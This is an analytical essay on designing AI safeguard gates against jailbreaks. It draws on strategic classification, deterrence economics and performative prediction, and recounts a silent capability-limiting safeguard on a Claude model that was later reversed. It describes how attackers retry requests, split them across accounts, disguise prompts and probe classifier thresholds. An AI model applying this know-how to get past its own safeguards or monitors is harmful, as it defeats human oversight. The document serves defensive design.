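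Han and Zhu's remedy is to simulate, after each safe or redirected reply, the prompts an attacker might send next, and to store any that would succeed. Their system then blocks new prompts that closely resemble those or earlier successful ones. This allows a soft response at first and a firm refusal once the conversation approaches something dangerous. They call a blocked prompt "fragile safety" if many of its close variants would get through, because the defender was merely lucky with the wording.

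In tests with an automated attacker and 100 queries per run, the defense cut the average number of jailbreaks of DeepSeek-V3 from 46.4 to 17.7. On Llama-3.1-70B, it cut them only from 33.8 to 27.2. The experiments compare this defense with no defense, so they don't show how much harm the redirections caused. Han and Zhu also infer from the small number of blocks the defense triggered that it leaves ordinary use mostly intact, but this is much weaker evidence than a test on harmless requests.

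### Limits, memory and fallback

An operator can counter repeated attempts without giving up partial help. The simplest way is to limit the number of attempts. If each try has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once is 27 percent with three tries, compared with 88 percent with 20. Suspending accounts also helps. If each failed attempt carries a 5 percent risk of suspension, the chance of success within 20 tries falls from 88 to 66 percent. With a 20 percent risk, it falls to 36 percent.

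These measures assume that the operator can tell when two requests come from the same person. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that when attackers can retry through accounts the service can't link, no defense based on request histories can both stop them and refuse few honest users. They conclude that operators need further measures, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for new accounts or control over how people use the answers.

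The operator can score a conversation as a whole. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe even though every message passes its own check. Its proposed system tracks how far the topic has drifted, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the model is becoming more compliant.

*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) points out that a weighted average of the messages' risk scores can't capture persistence. Twenty messages that each score 0.4 average 0.4, the same as one message, and an average can never exceed the highest single score. The paper's formula instead starts from the highest score and adds to it when risky messages persist or fall into several categories. It caught 90.8 percent of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of 10,066 harmless conversations.

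Those are good figures for such a lightweight method, but attacks made up more than 5 percent of the test set. If only one conversation in a thousand were an attack, about 93 percent of the flags would fall on honest users. Such flags would be a poor basis for outright refusal, though they could justify a closer check. The attacks also came from an existing collection, so their writers had no chance to adapt to the formula.

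With fallback, a harmful user gains nothing dangerous by asking repeatedly or combining answers, provided the weaker model can do nothing he couldn't already do with other tools. Fallback also reduces the reward for gaming. Suppose the fallback in the mixed-stakes example is worth 40 percent of full help to everyone. A harmful user then gains 6 instead of 10 by disguising his request, so the threshold can come down from 79 to 67. Honest users lose the equivalent of about 9.9 full answers, which is less than under the straight ramp and about a third of the loss under plain refusal.

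All 49 harmful users also get the weaker model's help, so the choice between a fallback and a refusal depends on how much that help adds to what they could already do. A harmful user with easy access to an equivalent model could get the same help after a refusal. In that case, the lower threshold would be safe even without a fallback, and the fallback would mainly save honest users the trouble of finding another tool.

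Whether a fallback is harmless also changes with time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Its draft scale would rate a bypass that let a model find Log4Shell as severe if no other tool could find the flaw, but gives the same behavior the lowest rating today because every scanner detects it. Conversely, a harmless fallback can become harmful if the operator upgrades to a model that adds capabilities beyond those of public tools.

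### Equal penalties and larger offenses

An older argument in the economics of law favors grading for a reason unrelated to disguise. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, Stigler (1974) observed that if the law executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, the penalty gives someone who has decided on assault no reason to stop short of murder. Similarly, a thief who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars is not deterred from taking five thousand instead. Economists call the extra discouragement from committing the worse of two offenses **marginal deterrence**.

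A binary gate can create the same incentive. Suppose a harmful user values the answer to a small question at 4 and the answer to a large one at 10. The gate refuses both, and getting past it takes an effort of 9 for either, so only the large question is worth the effort. If the gate answered the small one, he might settle for that.

He might also take the small answer and then disguise the large question, so marginal deterrence works on a gate only if he would accept the small answer instead of the large one. It applies more directly to account suspensions, which are real penalties. If an operator suspends people equally for borderline and extreme requests, anyone willing to risk an account has a reason to seek the most valuable answer. Stigler adds that convicting innocent people also weakens deterrence, because staying innocent then offers less protection. Wrongful suspensions would have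 the same effect.

California's "three strikes" law gives some evidence that people respond like this. The law greatly increased repeat offenders' penalties for a broad set of crimes, which narrowed the gap between penalties for lesser and more serious ones. *I'd rather be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* (Iyengar, 2008) estimates that participation in crime fell by 28 percent among people facing a third strike. But the probability that they committed violent crimes rose by 9 percentage points, and more offenders moved to neighboring states to commit crimes. Prison is a much heavier penalty than a refused request, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to what would happen with AI systems. However, users might similarly leave a strict AI service for a more permissive one.

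Lighter penalties for lesser offenses attract people who would otherwise have committed no offense, according to *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009). Similarly, answering minor harmful questions helps users who would never have bothered to disguise one. In Bond and Hagerty's model, whether lighter penalties help overall depends on how stretched enforcement is. The authority can investigate only one of two people. When both commit serious crimes, each is less likely to face a penalty, and some reduction in the penalty for moderate crime always helps. When crime is low, the maximum penalty for everything is often best. An operator with a fixed number of human reviewers faces a similar constraint during a wave of attacks, although automated classifiers can examine every request.

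*A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* shows that graded penalties help when offenders face the same chance of getting caught whatever they do. If an authority can direct its effort at particular acts, the best penalties are equal. AI operators can direct their effort this way to some extent, since they train separate classifiers for different subjects and can check the most dangerous subjects more closely. That favors a firm refusal for those subjects, with extra scrutiny instead of a graded response.

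At the other end of the scale, Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, conclude that the law should permit some very minor harmful acts. They assume that the authority monitors all acts at the same rate but can vary how it prosecutes and punishes them. The equivalent for a gate is to answer the least harmful requests in full, even though a few of the senders mean harm.

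## How much should users be able to see of the gate?

For most safeguards, a reasonable compromise is to tell users that the safeguard acted and in which subject area, but not how close the request came to passing. A secret gate is harder to game at first, but simulations suggest this advantage disappears once users share what happened to them. Secrecy also hurts honest users, who can't correct or report a mistake they can't see. Anthropic announced an invisible safeguard in June 2026 and abandoned it within days.

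### What each level of visibility gives away

An operator can publish the rule, show each request's score, show only that it flagged a request, or show nothing.

| What users see | What someone probing the gate learns | What an honest user can do |
|---|---|---|
| The rule itself | Which disguise takes the least effort, without sending a request | Check a request in advance |
| The score of each request | Whether a change helped, and by how much | See how far a request is from passing |
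| Only a flag | Which side of the threshold the request is on | Edit the request, report a mistake or use another tool |
| Nothing | Only what the quality of the answer suggests | Very little, because the mistake is invisible |

Anthropic's current safeguards name the policy area that triggered a refusal, according to *Refusals and fallback*, the company's guide for developers. The guide's sample refusal names cybersecurity and adds a one-sentence explanation, but gives no score. The programmer and the intruder both learn that a request failed, but the intruder can't see whether his latest wording brought him closer to passing.

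A graded response can show a user whether rewording his request made it look safer to the gate. Suppose his request scores 30 on a scale from 1 to 100, where higher scores look safer, and he rewrites it so that it scores 40. A gate with a threshold of 52 refuses both versions, so he sees no progress. If the gate gives more help at 40 than at 30, he can tell from the fuller answer that the change worked.

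Information theory measures the difference in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a binary gate refuses 95 percent of a prober's attempts, each response carries only about 0.3 bits on average, because he can usually predict it. Suppose a graded gate also gives full help 5 percent of the time, but divides the other attempts evenly among three lower levels of help. Each response then carries about 1.8 bits on average, or about six times as much. A score from 1 to 100 could carry up to 6.6 bits.

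These figures are upper limits on what he can learn about the gate, because he has to tell from the answer how much help he got. A missing detail is harder to notice than a label naming a weaker model, especially for someone who doesn't know what a complete answer looks like.

The extra information is harmless if the gate rises slowly enough that disguise is never worth the effort, as in Braverman and Garg's model. But if the operator has overestimated how much effort disguise takes, a visible graded response makes it easier for users to find where the gate rises too fast.

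### Does hiding the rule reduce mistakes?

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied an operator that designs its classifier for well-informed users but then keeps it secret. Each user sees some past decisions, guesses the rule from them and responds to the guess. The researchers define the **price of opacity** as

price of opacity = error rate when users respond to their guess − error rate when they respond to the real rule

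A positive price means that the operator would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

Even a small error in users' guess about the threshold can lead to many wrong decisions. Users who disguise a request change it just enough to pass, so they end up right at the boundary, where a small error is most likely to change the decision. An extreme case uses the 1-to-100 scale with one user at each score, a threshold of 100 and a disguise cost of 1/51 per point. If users know the threshold, the gate decides every request correctly. If they all believe it is 99, the harmless users from 50 to 98 raise their scores only to 99, and the gate refuses them along with the user who was already there. The guess is wrong about only one score in 100, but half of the gate's decisions are now wrong, so the price of opacity is 0.5.

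Secrecy can also reduce errors, because harmful users guess wrong too. In the model, anyone who gets help by acting on a guess would also have got it by knowing the rule, so hiding the rule can only add refusals. The price of opacity is the share of all requests that are harmless and refused because of secrecy, minus the share that are harmful and refused for the same reason.

Hiding the gate raises its error rate whenever secrecy changes more than twice as many decisions as the published gate would get wrong. This is because secrecy can only stop harmful requests that the published gate would have let through, and these already count among its errors. Suppose a published gate would get 2 percent of decisions wrong, and hiding it would change 5 percent of decisions. At most 2 of those 5 percentage points can be harmful requests, so at least 3 are harmless requests that are now wrongly blocked,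 and the error rate rises by at least 1 percentage point. Secrecy can therefore do little to improve a gate that already copes well with gaming.

Ghalme and colleagues tested the idea on 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper, using simulated applicants and Hardt and colleagues' algorithm. Secrecy reduced the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few past decisions, and by about 4 points even when each applicant had seen 4,096.

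When applicants had little information about the secret rule, it turned down roughly half of the qualified people it would have approved if they had known the rule. People with few useful contacts did worst. One simulated applicant would have received a loan on her real details, but the lender had refused all but one of her contacts on the site. She drew the wrong conclusion from their cases, changed her details and was turned down. A programmer could make the same mistake if colleagues gave her wrong advice about which words to avoid.

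Hiding the rule probably has smaller drawbacks for AI safeguards than for loans. Most honest users of a chatbot don't study its classifier, so they would send the same request whether or not the operator published the rule. Secrecy therefore doesn't hurt them and mainly hinders harmful users. An operator guarding against biological weapons might also accept large drawbacks from secrecy to stop a few more harmful requests.

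### Can an operator reveal part of the rule?

Operators can also give users some true information and leave them unsure about the rest. AI companies already do this when they list the subjects their classifiers cover but not what a classifier flags within each subject.

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models users who start with a shared belief about which classifiers are likely. The operator names a set of possible classifiers that must include the real one. Users rule out any classifier outside that set, then choose the request with the best expected result after subtracting the disguise cost.

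One of their examples shows how much an operator can gain when users are unsure of the threshold. Scores start out spread evenly from 0 to 2, people who start at 1.9 or above are qualified, and raising a score by one point takes as much effort as approval is worth. The best threshold the operator can publish is 2. But everyone who starts above 1 finds it worth the effort to reach 2, so the operator wrongly accepts the 45 percent of people who start between 1 and 1.9.

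Now suppose people know only that the threshold is either 1.8 or 2, and think 1.8 is 90 percent likely. Unqualified people aim for 1.8 at most, because the remaining 10 percent chance isn't worth the extra effort. Qualified people need to add so little that they aim for 2 to be safe. The real threshold is 2, so the operator makes no mistakes.

The right amount of doubt about the threshold can also help on the 1-to-100 scale, where each point of disguise takes 1/3 of a unit of effort. With a published threshold of 51, the harmful user at 49 spends 2/3 and gets in. Suppose users instead think there is a 50 percent chance that 51 is enough, and that otherwise the threshold is out of reach. The harmful user at 49 won't spend 2/3 on a 50 percent chance, but the harmless user at 50 will still spend 1/3. The gate is then perfectly accurate, and harmless users put in a total effort of 1/3, compared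 with 1 under the published threshold of 52. But if users thought the chance was below 1/3, the harmless user at 50 would give up too.

This works only while users are wrong about their chances. A request that scores 51 always gets full help, but users believe it does only half the time. If they see enough outcomes to learn this, the harmful user at 49 will start disguising his request. The operator also has to know what users believe to choose what to tell them. Even if the operator knows this, Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best set to reveal is computationally hard for arbitrary beliefs, though they give an efficient method for cases where users consider every candidate equally likely.

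Their most useful result for an operator compares revealing nothing with full disclosure. For a single threshold at or above the true dividing line, revealing nothing never lets in more unqualified people than full disclosure does. Full disclosure never turns away more qualified people than any other policy. This agrees with Ghalme and colleagues' finding that secrecy only takes help away. An operator therefore has a reason to disclose less if it mainly fears harmful answers, and more if it mainly fears refusing honest users.

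Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, drop the assumption that users attach probabilities to the candidate classifiers. Their users are cautious and disguise themselves only if they can pass every classifier in the announced set. Hikri and Rosenfeld compare this to an employer who says that an interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. An applicant who is strong in both has little to prepare, but one who is strong in only one has to prepare for the other as well, which may be too much work.

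In this model, hiding which features count can improve accuracy more than hiding only the threshold. Keeping only the threshold secret has the same effect as making disguise somewhat harder, and it can't raise accuracy above what the best classifier would achieve if nobody gamed it. In a test on artificial data, accuracy was 88.4 percent with the best public classifier, 94.5 percent with two possible classifiers, and 99.2 percent with three.

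More ambiguity isn't always better. In another test, as the set grew, the effort qualified people needed to be sure of acceptance fell at first, then rose moderately. Hikri and Rosenfeld also trained a classifier for full disclosure, then made it vague, using employment records from Alabama. As they allowed more vagueness, accuracy quickly dropped to 50 percent, no better than guessing. Accuracy improved instead when they designed the classifier and the ambiguity together. An operator can't assume that a gate built for informed users will work as well once it hides the details.

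The assumption that people are cautious suits a job applicant who has one interview and months to prepare, but it poorly describes a user who can send another request a few seconds after a refusal. That user doesn't need a disguise that is certain to pass, so a list of possible classifiers deters them less.

### What happens when users compare notes?

Geary and Gouk tested how long the benefit of secrecy lasts. They compared a hidden decision tree with a random mixture of two trees, the method whose deterrent effects they had analyzed in theory. Simulated users started with a list of candidate classifiers and considered each equally likely. The classifier then judged the users one at a time, and each user told the others the outcome. Five percent of these reports were wrong. After each report, the users updated their beliefs about which tree was in use.

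On the card fraud data, the hidden tree at first did at least as well as the mixture. Within about 100 reports, users had become confident enough about which tree was in use that its accuracy fell below the mixture's, to the level it would have had with full disclosure. Hiding a tree had a much larger initial advantage on the credit and housing data, but pooled reports removed it there too.

The mixture kept its advantage because users who know both trees still can't predict which one will classify them. Hiding the mixture helped further at first, but the added benefit faded as users learned. On the credit and housing data, users never fully worked out which trees were in the mixture, but the hidden mixture's accuracy still ended within 0.05 of the disclosed mixture's and above the best single tree's.

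The figure of 100 reports doesn't apply to AI safeguards. The simulated users chose from a list of candidate trees, but nobody outside an AI company has such a list for its possible classifiers. Requests in ordinary language also vary in far more ways than the records in these datasets. Learning the boundary should therefore take many more observations, but users of a popular service make a great many, and one person can publish a finding for others to use.

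Besides the problem of resent requests, randomization requires users to trust that the operator draws at random. Geary and Gouk suggest that earning that trust may require audits or randomness that the public can verify.

An operator might try to keep its classifier secret by changing it before users have learned it. Shao and colleagues show how this can backfire. In their model, users respond to a weighted average of earlier classifiers, and a number γ between 0 and 1 describes their memory. When γ is near 0, users consider only the latest classifier they know about. When it is near 1, they give all the earlier ones almost equal weight.

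Secrecy can multiply the operator's worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ) compared with full disclosure, or about 10 when γ is 0.9. In other cases, the multiplier is the largest number of different original requests that users could make look identical. These results assume that some classifier would judge everyone correctly if users knew it, and that the operator doesn't choose classifiers at random.

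The main reason not to keep the rule secret is that secrecy makes the operator's data harder to interpret. When users know the current rule, those who can't pass have no reason to change their requests, so the operator sees the originals. Users who are responding to an old rule may disguise their requests even though it gains them nothing. The operator then learns that it made a mistake, but can't tell which original request the disguised one came from.

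An AI company depends less on live traffic than the operator in this model because it has other sources of data, such as examples that its own experts write. The multipliers are also worst cases. Still, using frequent changes to restore the advantage of secrecy has a downside.

### Fable 5's silent safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card describing the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. In the original version, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would give less effective help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. The card's examples were building pipelines for a model's initial training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and specialized chips. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

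For cybersecurity and biology, Fable 5 visibly handed flagged requests to another model. For this category, it would keep answering and the user would see no notice. The system card named three methods by which Anthropic might weaken the answers:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives.
- **Steering vectors** shift the model's activations, as in the steering methods described earlier.
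- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** changes the model's behavior by training only a small number of its parameters, or a small set of added ones.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic argued that a technical safeguard would also keep Claude from helping the people most willing to break that rule.

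Researchers and developers began objecting within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports criticism from people who often disagree about AI policy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to covertly lose access to a tool for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others.

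Some of this criticism was about the restriction itself and would have applied to a visible safeguard too. Willison objected to both the restriction and the fact that it was hidden, and after the reversal he wrote that Anthropic should drop the whole category.

On June 10, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologized and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic's developer account, quoted in a later post by Willison, said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week, and that developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change in a revision dated June 11.

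Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers against new threats. It didn't explain how this was connected to visibility, but two explanations are plausible. A visible notice gives probers a clearer signal, so the operator may need a wider safety margin. Users may also see false positives that would have gone unnoticed under the silent safeguard.

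### What does silence protect?

The best argument for a silent gate is that people trying to get past it can't easily tell whether they succeeded. Someone testing disguised requests against a visible gate knows at once which ones failed, but with a silent gate they have to judge whether each answer is worse than it should be, and weak answers have many causes. Suppose 5 percent of ordinary answers disappoint users for unrelated reasons and a silent gate weakens another 0.03 percent. The gate then accounts for only about 1 in 170 disappointing answers.

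Silence about the gate is weaker protection against experts who can measure the result. An organization that trains language models can run the code it receives and compare its speed with earlier work. It may find a pattern across many answers even though no single answer proves anything. An organization that has never seen the model's full ability has less to compare against, so silence probably slows experts down without stopping them.

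Honest users face the same uncertainty, usually with less time and skill to resolve it. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model reached its limit or the safeguard misjudged her, so she has no reason to edit the request, switch tools or report a mistake. Anthropic tells users that reports of incorrect blocks help it narrow and improve its visible safeguards. A silent safeguard gets far fewer useful reports, so its false positives could persist unless the company finds them itself.

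A silently weakened answer can also do more damage than a refusal. If the programmer asks for vulnerabilities and the safeguard blocks her request, she knows she still has to check her code. If it returns only the minor flaws without telling her that it left others out, she may conclude that the product is safe and release it. Anthropic didn't apply its silent safeguard to cybersecurity, but there is a similar risk in any field where people act on an answer.

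The loss of trust also extends far beyond the affected requests. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect a very small share of traffic, but nobody outside the company could tell which requests those were, so people working near the boundary had reason to doubt every answer.

Not telling users about a fallback might still be justified when almost everyone who triggers the safeguard is harmful and a bad answer can't hurt the rest. Work on language models doesn't fit those conditions well, because legitimate research and developing a competing product can involve the same tasks. A visible fallback gives more information to people probing the safeguard, but it also lets honest users protect themselves from its mistakes.

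### Charging for blocked requests

An operator can keep its notices visible but make it expensive to collect many of them. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks. This means attackers pay for some of their failed probes.

Charging for blocked requests affects probers much more than honest users when false positives are rare. Suppose each blocked request costs 10 cents. If all of the roughly 198,000 attempts in the tests of Anthropic's cascade had been blocked, the attackers would have paid about $19,800. A researcher who sends 1,000 harmless requests a month, with 1 percent wrongly blocked, would pay $1 a month for requests that Fable never answered. If 30 percent were wrongly blocked, she would pay $30 a month.

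This explains why Anthropic charges only in the categories with the lowest false positive rates and exempts cybersecurity. Its comparison of those rates is dated September 2026, so the list of charged categories could change as the classifiers change.

Charging for each blocked request also works against an attacker who gets around a per-person limit by spreading attempts over many accounts, because the total charge is the same however many accounts the attacker uses.

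A well-funded attacker may consider $19,800 a small expense, though, and the charge does little to deter people who copy a published disguise.

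## Where does repeated retraining lead?

Repeated retraining can settle on one gate or keep switching between a looser gate and a stricter one. Even when it settles, the operator could usually have done better by committing in advance to a gate that reacts less strongly to the risk score. Keeping to that gate is hard because each new batch of data makes one that reacts more strongly look better.

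### The retraining cycle

The operator deploys a gate, users adapt, and the operator retrains the gate on the requests they now send and redeploys it. In the 1-to-100 example, suppose each point of disguise reduces a user's net benefit by a third of the value of full help. Suppose also that there is one user at each score, only harmful users disguise their requests, and expert reviewers later find out which requests were harmful.

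The operator starts with a threshold of 50, and the harmful users at 48 and 49 raise their scores to 50. Two of the three requests at 50 are now harmful, so retraining moves the threshold to 51. The user who started at 48 gives up, while the one who started at 49 goes up to 51. The only request left at 50 is harmless, so the next round of retraining moves the threshold back to 50, and both harmful users return to that score. Each new threshold would make one mistake on the records used to choose it, but it makes two once users adjust their scores.

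Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such loops. A prediction is **performative** if acting on it changes the thing it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. For a gate with settings θ, let D(θ) be the requests that arrive once the gate is in use. Then

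performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on D(θ)

The best gate is the one with the lowest performative risk. In strategic classification, this is the gate an operator would choose as leader of the game. A stable gate, or fixed point, only has to be the best one for the data it produces. Retraining searches for a stable gate, because it compares all the candidates on the current data and ignores how users would respond to each one.

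Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable gate under three conditions:

- **The loss is strongly convex**, with strength γ. It curves upward around one best setting, so a small change in the data can't move that setting far.
- **The loss is smooth**, with constant β. Its slope changes gradually as the settings or the data change.
- **Users don't react too strongly.** Changing the settings by one unit shifts the data by at most ε, and ε is less than γ/β.

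Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable gate by εβ/γ or less. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to about a thousandth. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the conditions fails. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, although the best choice is 1/2.

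An AI safeguard is unlikely to meet all three conditions. A count of wrong decisions jumps whenever the threshold passes a user's score, so it is neither smooth nor convex, and the loss of a large neural network isn't convex either. The theorem shows that retraining can settle, but it is weak evidence that retraining any particular safeguard will.

A stable gate may also be a bad one. Perdomo and colleagues show that when the loss doesn't change too quickly with the data, every stable gate lies within a certain distance of the best gate, but that distance can be large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining reliably converges to the gate with the highest performative risk. Searching directly for the best gate is also hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves, under a standard assumption, that no efficient method can always find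 even a gate that no small change would improve.

### Why a sharp threshold may never settle

The alternating threshold is an instance of a general result. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) studies a population in which some people never change their inputs and the rest always choose their best response. If everyone games perfectly, a stable threshold exists. In the 1-to-100 example it could be 52, because the harmless users at 50 and 51 have all moved up to 52, leaving nobody below the threshold who looks wrongly refused. If nobody games, 50 is stable. For any mixture of the two groups, no stable threshold exists, and retraining alternates between the ordinary threshold and a stricter one.

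The threshold swings because perfect gamers leave a gap just below it. Anyone close enough to reach the threshold has already done so, and only people who never game remain in the gap. Lowering the threshold therefore seems to help honest people at no risk, until the gamers respond. In a simulation of 100,000 people, the threshold swung widely even when only 1 percent of them never gamed.

Real people seldom respond so precisely. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that US lenders in 2003 commonly required a credit score of 620 for their best rates. Perfect gaming would have left a gap just below 620, but the actual distribution of scores was smooth there. In the researchers' alternative model, each person responds to a slightly wrong idea of the threshold. Some overshoot and others fall short, so a small change in the threshold changes the data only slightly. This guarantees that there exists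 a threshold that small adjustments wouldn't improve, even if some people never game the score.

Users of an AI system have to guess where the boundary is, so their responses are probably noisy too. Repeated retraining of a safeguard is therefore more likely to settle than the sharp model implies.

### Why a flatter rule does better

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, compare the fixed point with the best rule that an operator can commit to. Their rule is graded, with help rising in a straight line as the score rises. Applied to an AI safeguard, the model has five steps:

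1. Each user has a natural score n, which is how safe the request looks before any gaming. The ideal amount of help equals n.
2. Each user also has a gaming ability g, because some people find disguise easier than others or want the help more.
3. The operator announces a rule with slope b, under which help = b × score + a constant.
4. Users raise their scores until more disguise would take more effort than the extra help is worth. A steeper rule rewards each point more, so the score becomes n + m × b × g, where m is how easy gaming is in general.
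5. The operator's loss is the average squared difference between the help and n.

This loss has two parts. Lost information is the error that would remain even if the operator used the scores perfectly, because a high score may come from a safe request or from a user skilled at gaming the score. Misused information is the additional error from using a rule that isn't the best one for those scores.

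In Frankel and Kartik's example, n and g vary by the same amount and independently of each other, and m is 1. With the best choice of constant, the total is

loss = (1 − b)² + b⁴

The (1 − b)² term comes from responding too weakly to real differences between requests. The b⁴ term comes from gaming, which adds b × g to the score. The rule multiplies this by b, which gives b² × g of unearned help, and squaring that produces the b⁴ factor.

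| Rule | Slope b | Lost information | Misused information | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Naive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Committed optimum | 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |

An operator whose data come from before the gate existed picks a slope of 1, because nobody had a reason to game the score and it equaled n. Each retraining then replaces a slope of b with 1/(1 + b²), so the slope goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and settles at about 0.68. At that slope the operator uses its data as well as possible, but a slope of 0.59 would reduce its loss by another 9 percent.

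The flatter rule does better because misused information is at its minimum of zero at the fixed point, so a small step away adds very little of it. Lost information isn't at a minimum there, so the same step reduces it noticeably. Lowering the slope by 0.01 reduces lost information by about 0.0064 and adds 0.0004 in misused information. Lowering it by 0.1 reduces lost information by ten times as much but adds about 90 times as much misused information. In economists' terms, the gain is first-order and the harm is second-order. The harm from each further step grows as the slope falls, and at a slope of 0.59 a further reduction is no longer worthwhile.

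If gaming gets easier, the best rule becomes flatter still. The general formula, again for independent n and g, is

loss = (1 − b)² + k² × b⁴

The loss is in units of the variance of n. The number k combines how easy gaming is with how much gaming ability varies, relative to the variation in natural scores. The best slope is 0.59 when k is 1, 1/3 when k is 3, and 0.16 when k is 10. At any fixed slope, the unearned help grows without limit as k rises, while the loss from ignoring the score never exceeds 1. The best slope therefore falls toward zero, where everyone gets the same help.

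Repeated retraining works badly when gaming is easy. Once k exceeds 2, the slope no longer settles. At k = 3, it ends up swinging between 0.87 and 0.13, with an average loss of 3, compared with 1 for ignoring the score and 0.56 for committing to a slope of 1/3.

Commitment can matter even more if the users with the least safe requests are also the best at gaming the score, as well-resourced intruders may be. Frankel and Kartik show that when this link is very strong, the fixed point can be barely better than ignoring the score while the committed rule is nearly perfect.

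The model is deliberately simple, treating too much help and too little help as equally bad and allowing only straight-line rules. Its main lesson also depends on users differing in how much they game the score. If everyone raised their score by the same amount, the operator could subtract that amount.

### A jailbreak detector that retrains on attacks

*Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) applies the idea of a fixed point to a jailbreak detector. The system first turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector then uses a flat boundary through the space of embeddings to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. Attackers see the detector and rewrite their prompts to disguise them, but the more they change a prompt, the more of its original meaning it loses.

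In each round, the operator collects prompts that people wrote in response to the current detector. It then finds the detector with the smallest weights that classifies every collected prompt correctly with a margin, deploys it, and starts again with a larger sample. The operator doesn't need a model of how attackers behave, because the sample reflects their behavior. Zhu and Han prove that this process converges to a single fixed point if applying the update to any two detectors brings them closer together. In practice, this requires that changing the detector has only a weak effect on what attackers send.

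The simulation fits the theory. The malicious prompts shift after the first deployment, and the detector's weights then settle quickly. But the results are plots of this movement, with no numbers for missed attacks or wrongly flagged prompts. They show that the detector stops changing, which could happen at a high or low error rate.

The method would also be hard to use in dual-use fields, because it needs a detector that classifies every collected prompt correctly. No such detector exists if the programmer and the intruder send the same words. The method also needs more than 100,000 fresh prompts to guarantee a single round of retraining, by the paper's formula, for an embedding of 1,000 numbers and a tolerated error rate of 1 percent.

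The attacker's formula also appears to contain a sign error. As printed, rewriting moves malicious prompts further into the region that the detector blocks. If the simulation used this formula, we can infer little from its convergence about real attackers, who would move their prompts the other way.

Even with these problems solved, the method is designed to find a fixed point. Zhu and Han show that their fixed point is a Nash equilibrium, in which the detector and the attackers each respond as well as possible to the other. Frankel and Kartik's argument suggests that an operator who can commit to a policy in advance could often do better than at such an equilibrium.

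### The temptation to sharpen the gate

Gradual gates that nobody games also depend on commitment. Braverman and Garg proved that these gates are the most efficient in their model. In their two-score example, a gate that gave harmful requests a 50 percent chance of help left nobody with a reason to disguise a request and made 75 percent of its decisions correctly, compared with 50 percent for the best yes-or-no gate.

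The operator's records then show every harmful request at 1 and every harmless one at 2. A gate that always refused at 1 would have made no mistakes on those records. But if the operator switches to it, all the harmful users move to 2 and accuracy drops to 50 percent. The harmful users had stayed at 1 only because the old gate did not always refuse there.

Braverman and Garg prove (Theorem 2) that this instability is unavoidable. If a random gate is more accurate than every yes-or-no gate, the operator can always find another gate that does better on the data the random gate produces. To see why, suppose a random gate is already the best one for its own data and gives some score a chance of help between 0 and 1. Harmful and harmless requests must balance exactly at that score, since otherwise the operator would do better by always helping or always refusing there. When they balance, the chance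 of help there adds nothing to accuracy, and a yes-or-no gate that refuses at that score does at least as well overall. Braverman and Garg add that this yes-or-no gate may not be stable either.

Partial answers create the same temptation. On the 1-to-100 scale, the gradual gate gives a third of the help to a harmful user at 49 and withholds a third from a harmless user at 50. Staff who worry about misuse will want to cut off the user at 49, while those who hear customers' complaints will want to give the user at 50 full help. The records support both requests, and both lead to the same sharp threshold.

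### What could make commitment credible?

Some of the pressure on an AI developer to retrain is public. A reported bypass is a concrete failure, while the gaming that a sharper gate would provoke hasn't happened yet. Before it restored access to Fable 5, for instance, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the bypass researchers had found in the model.

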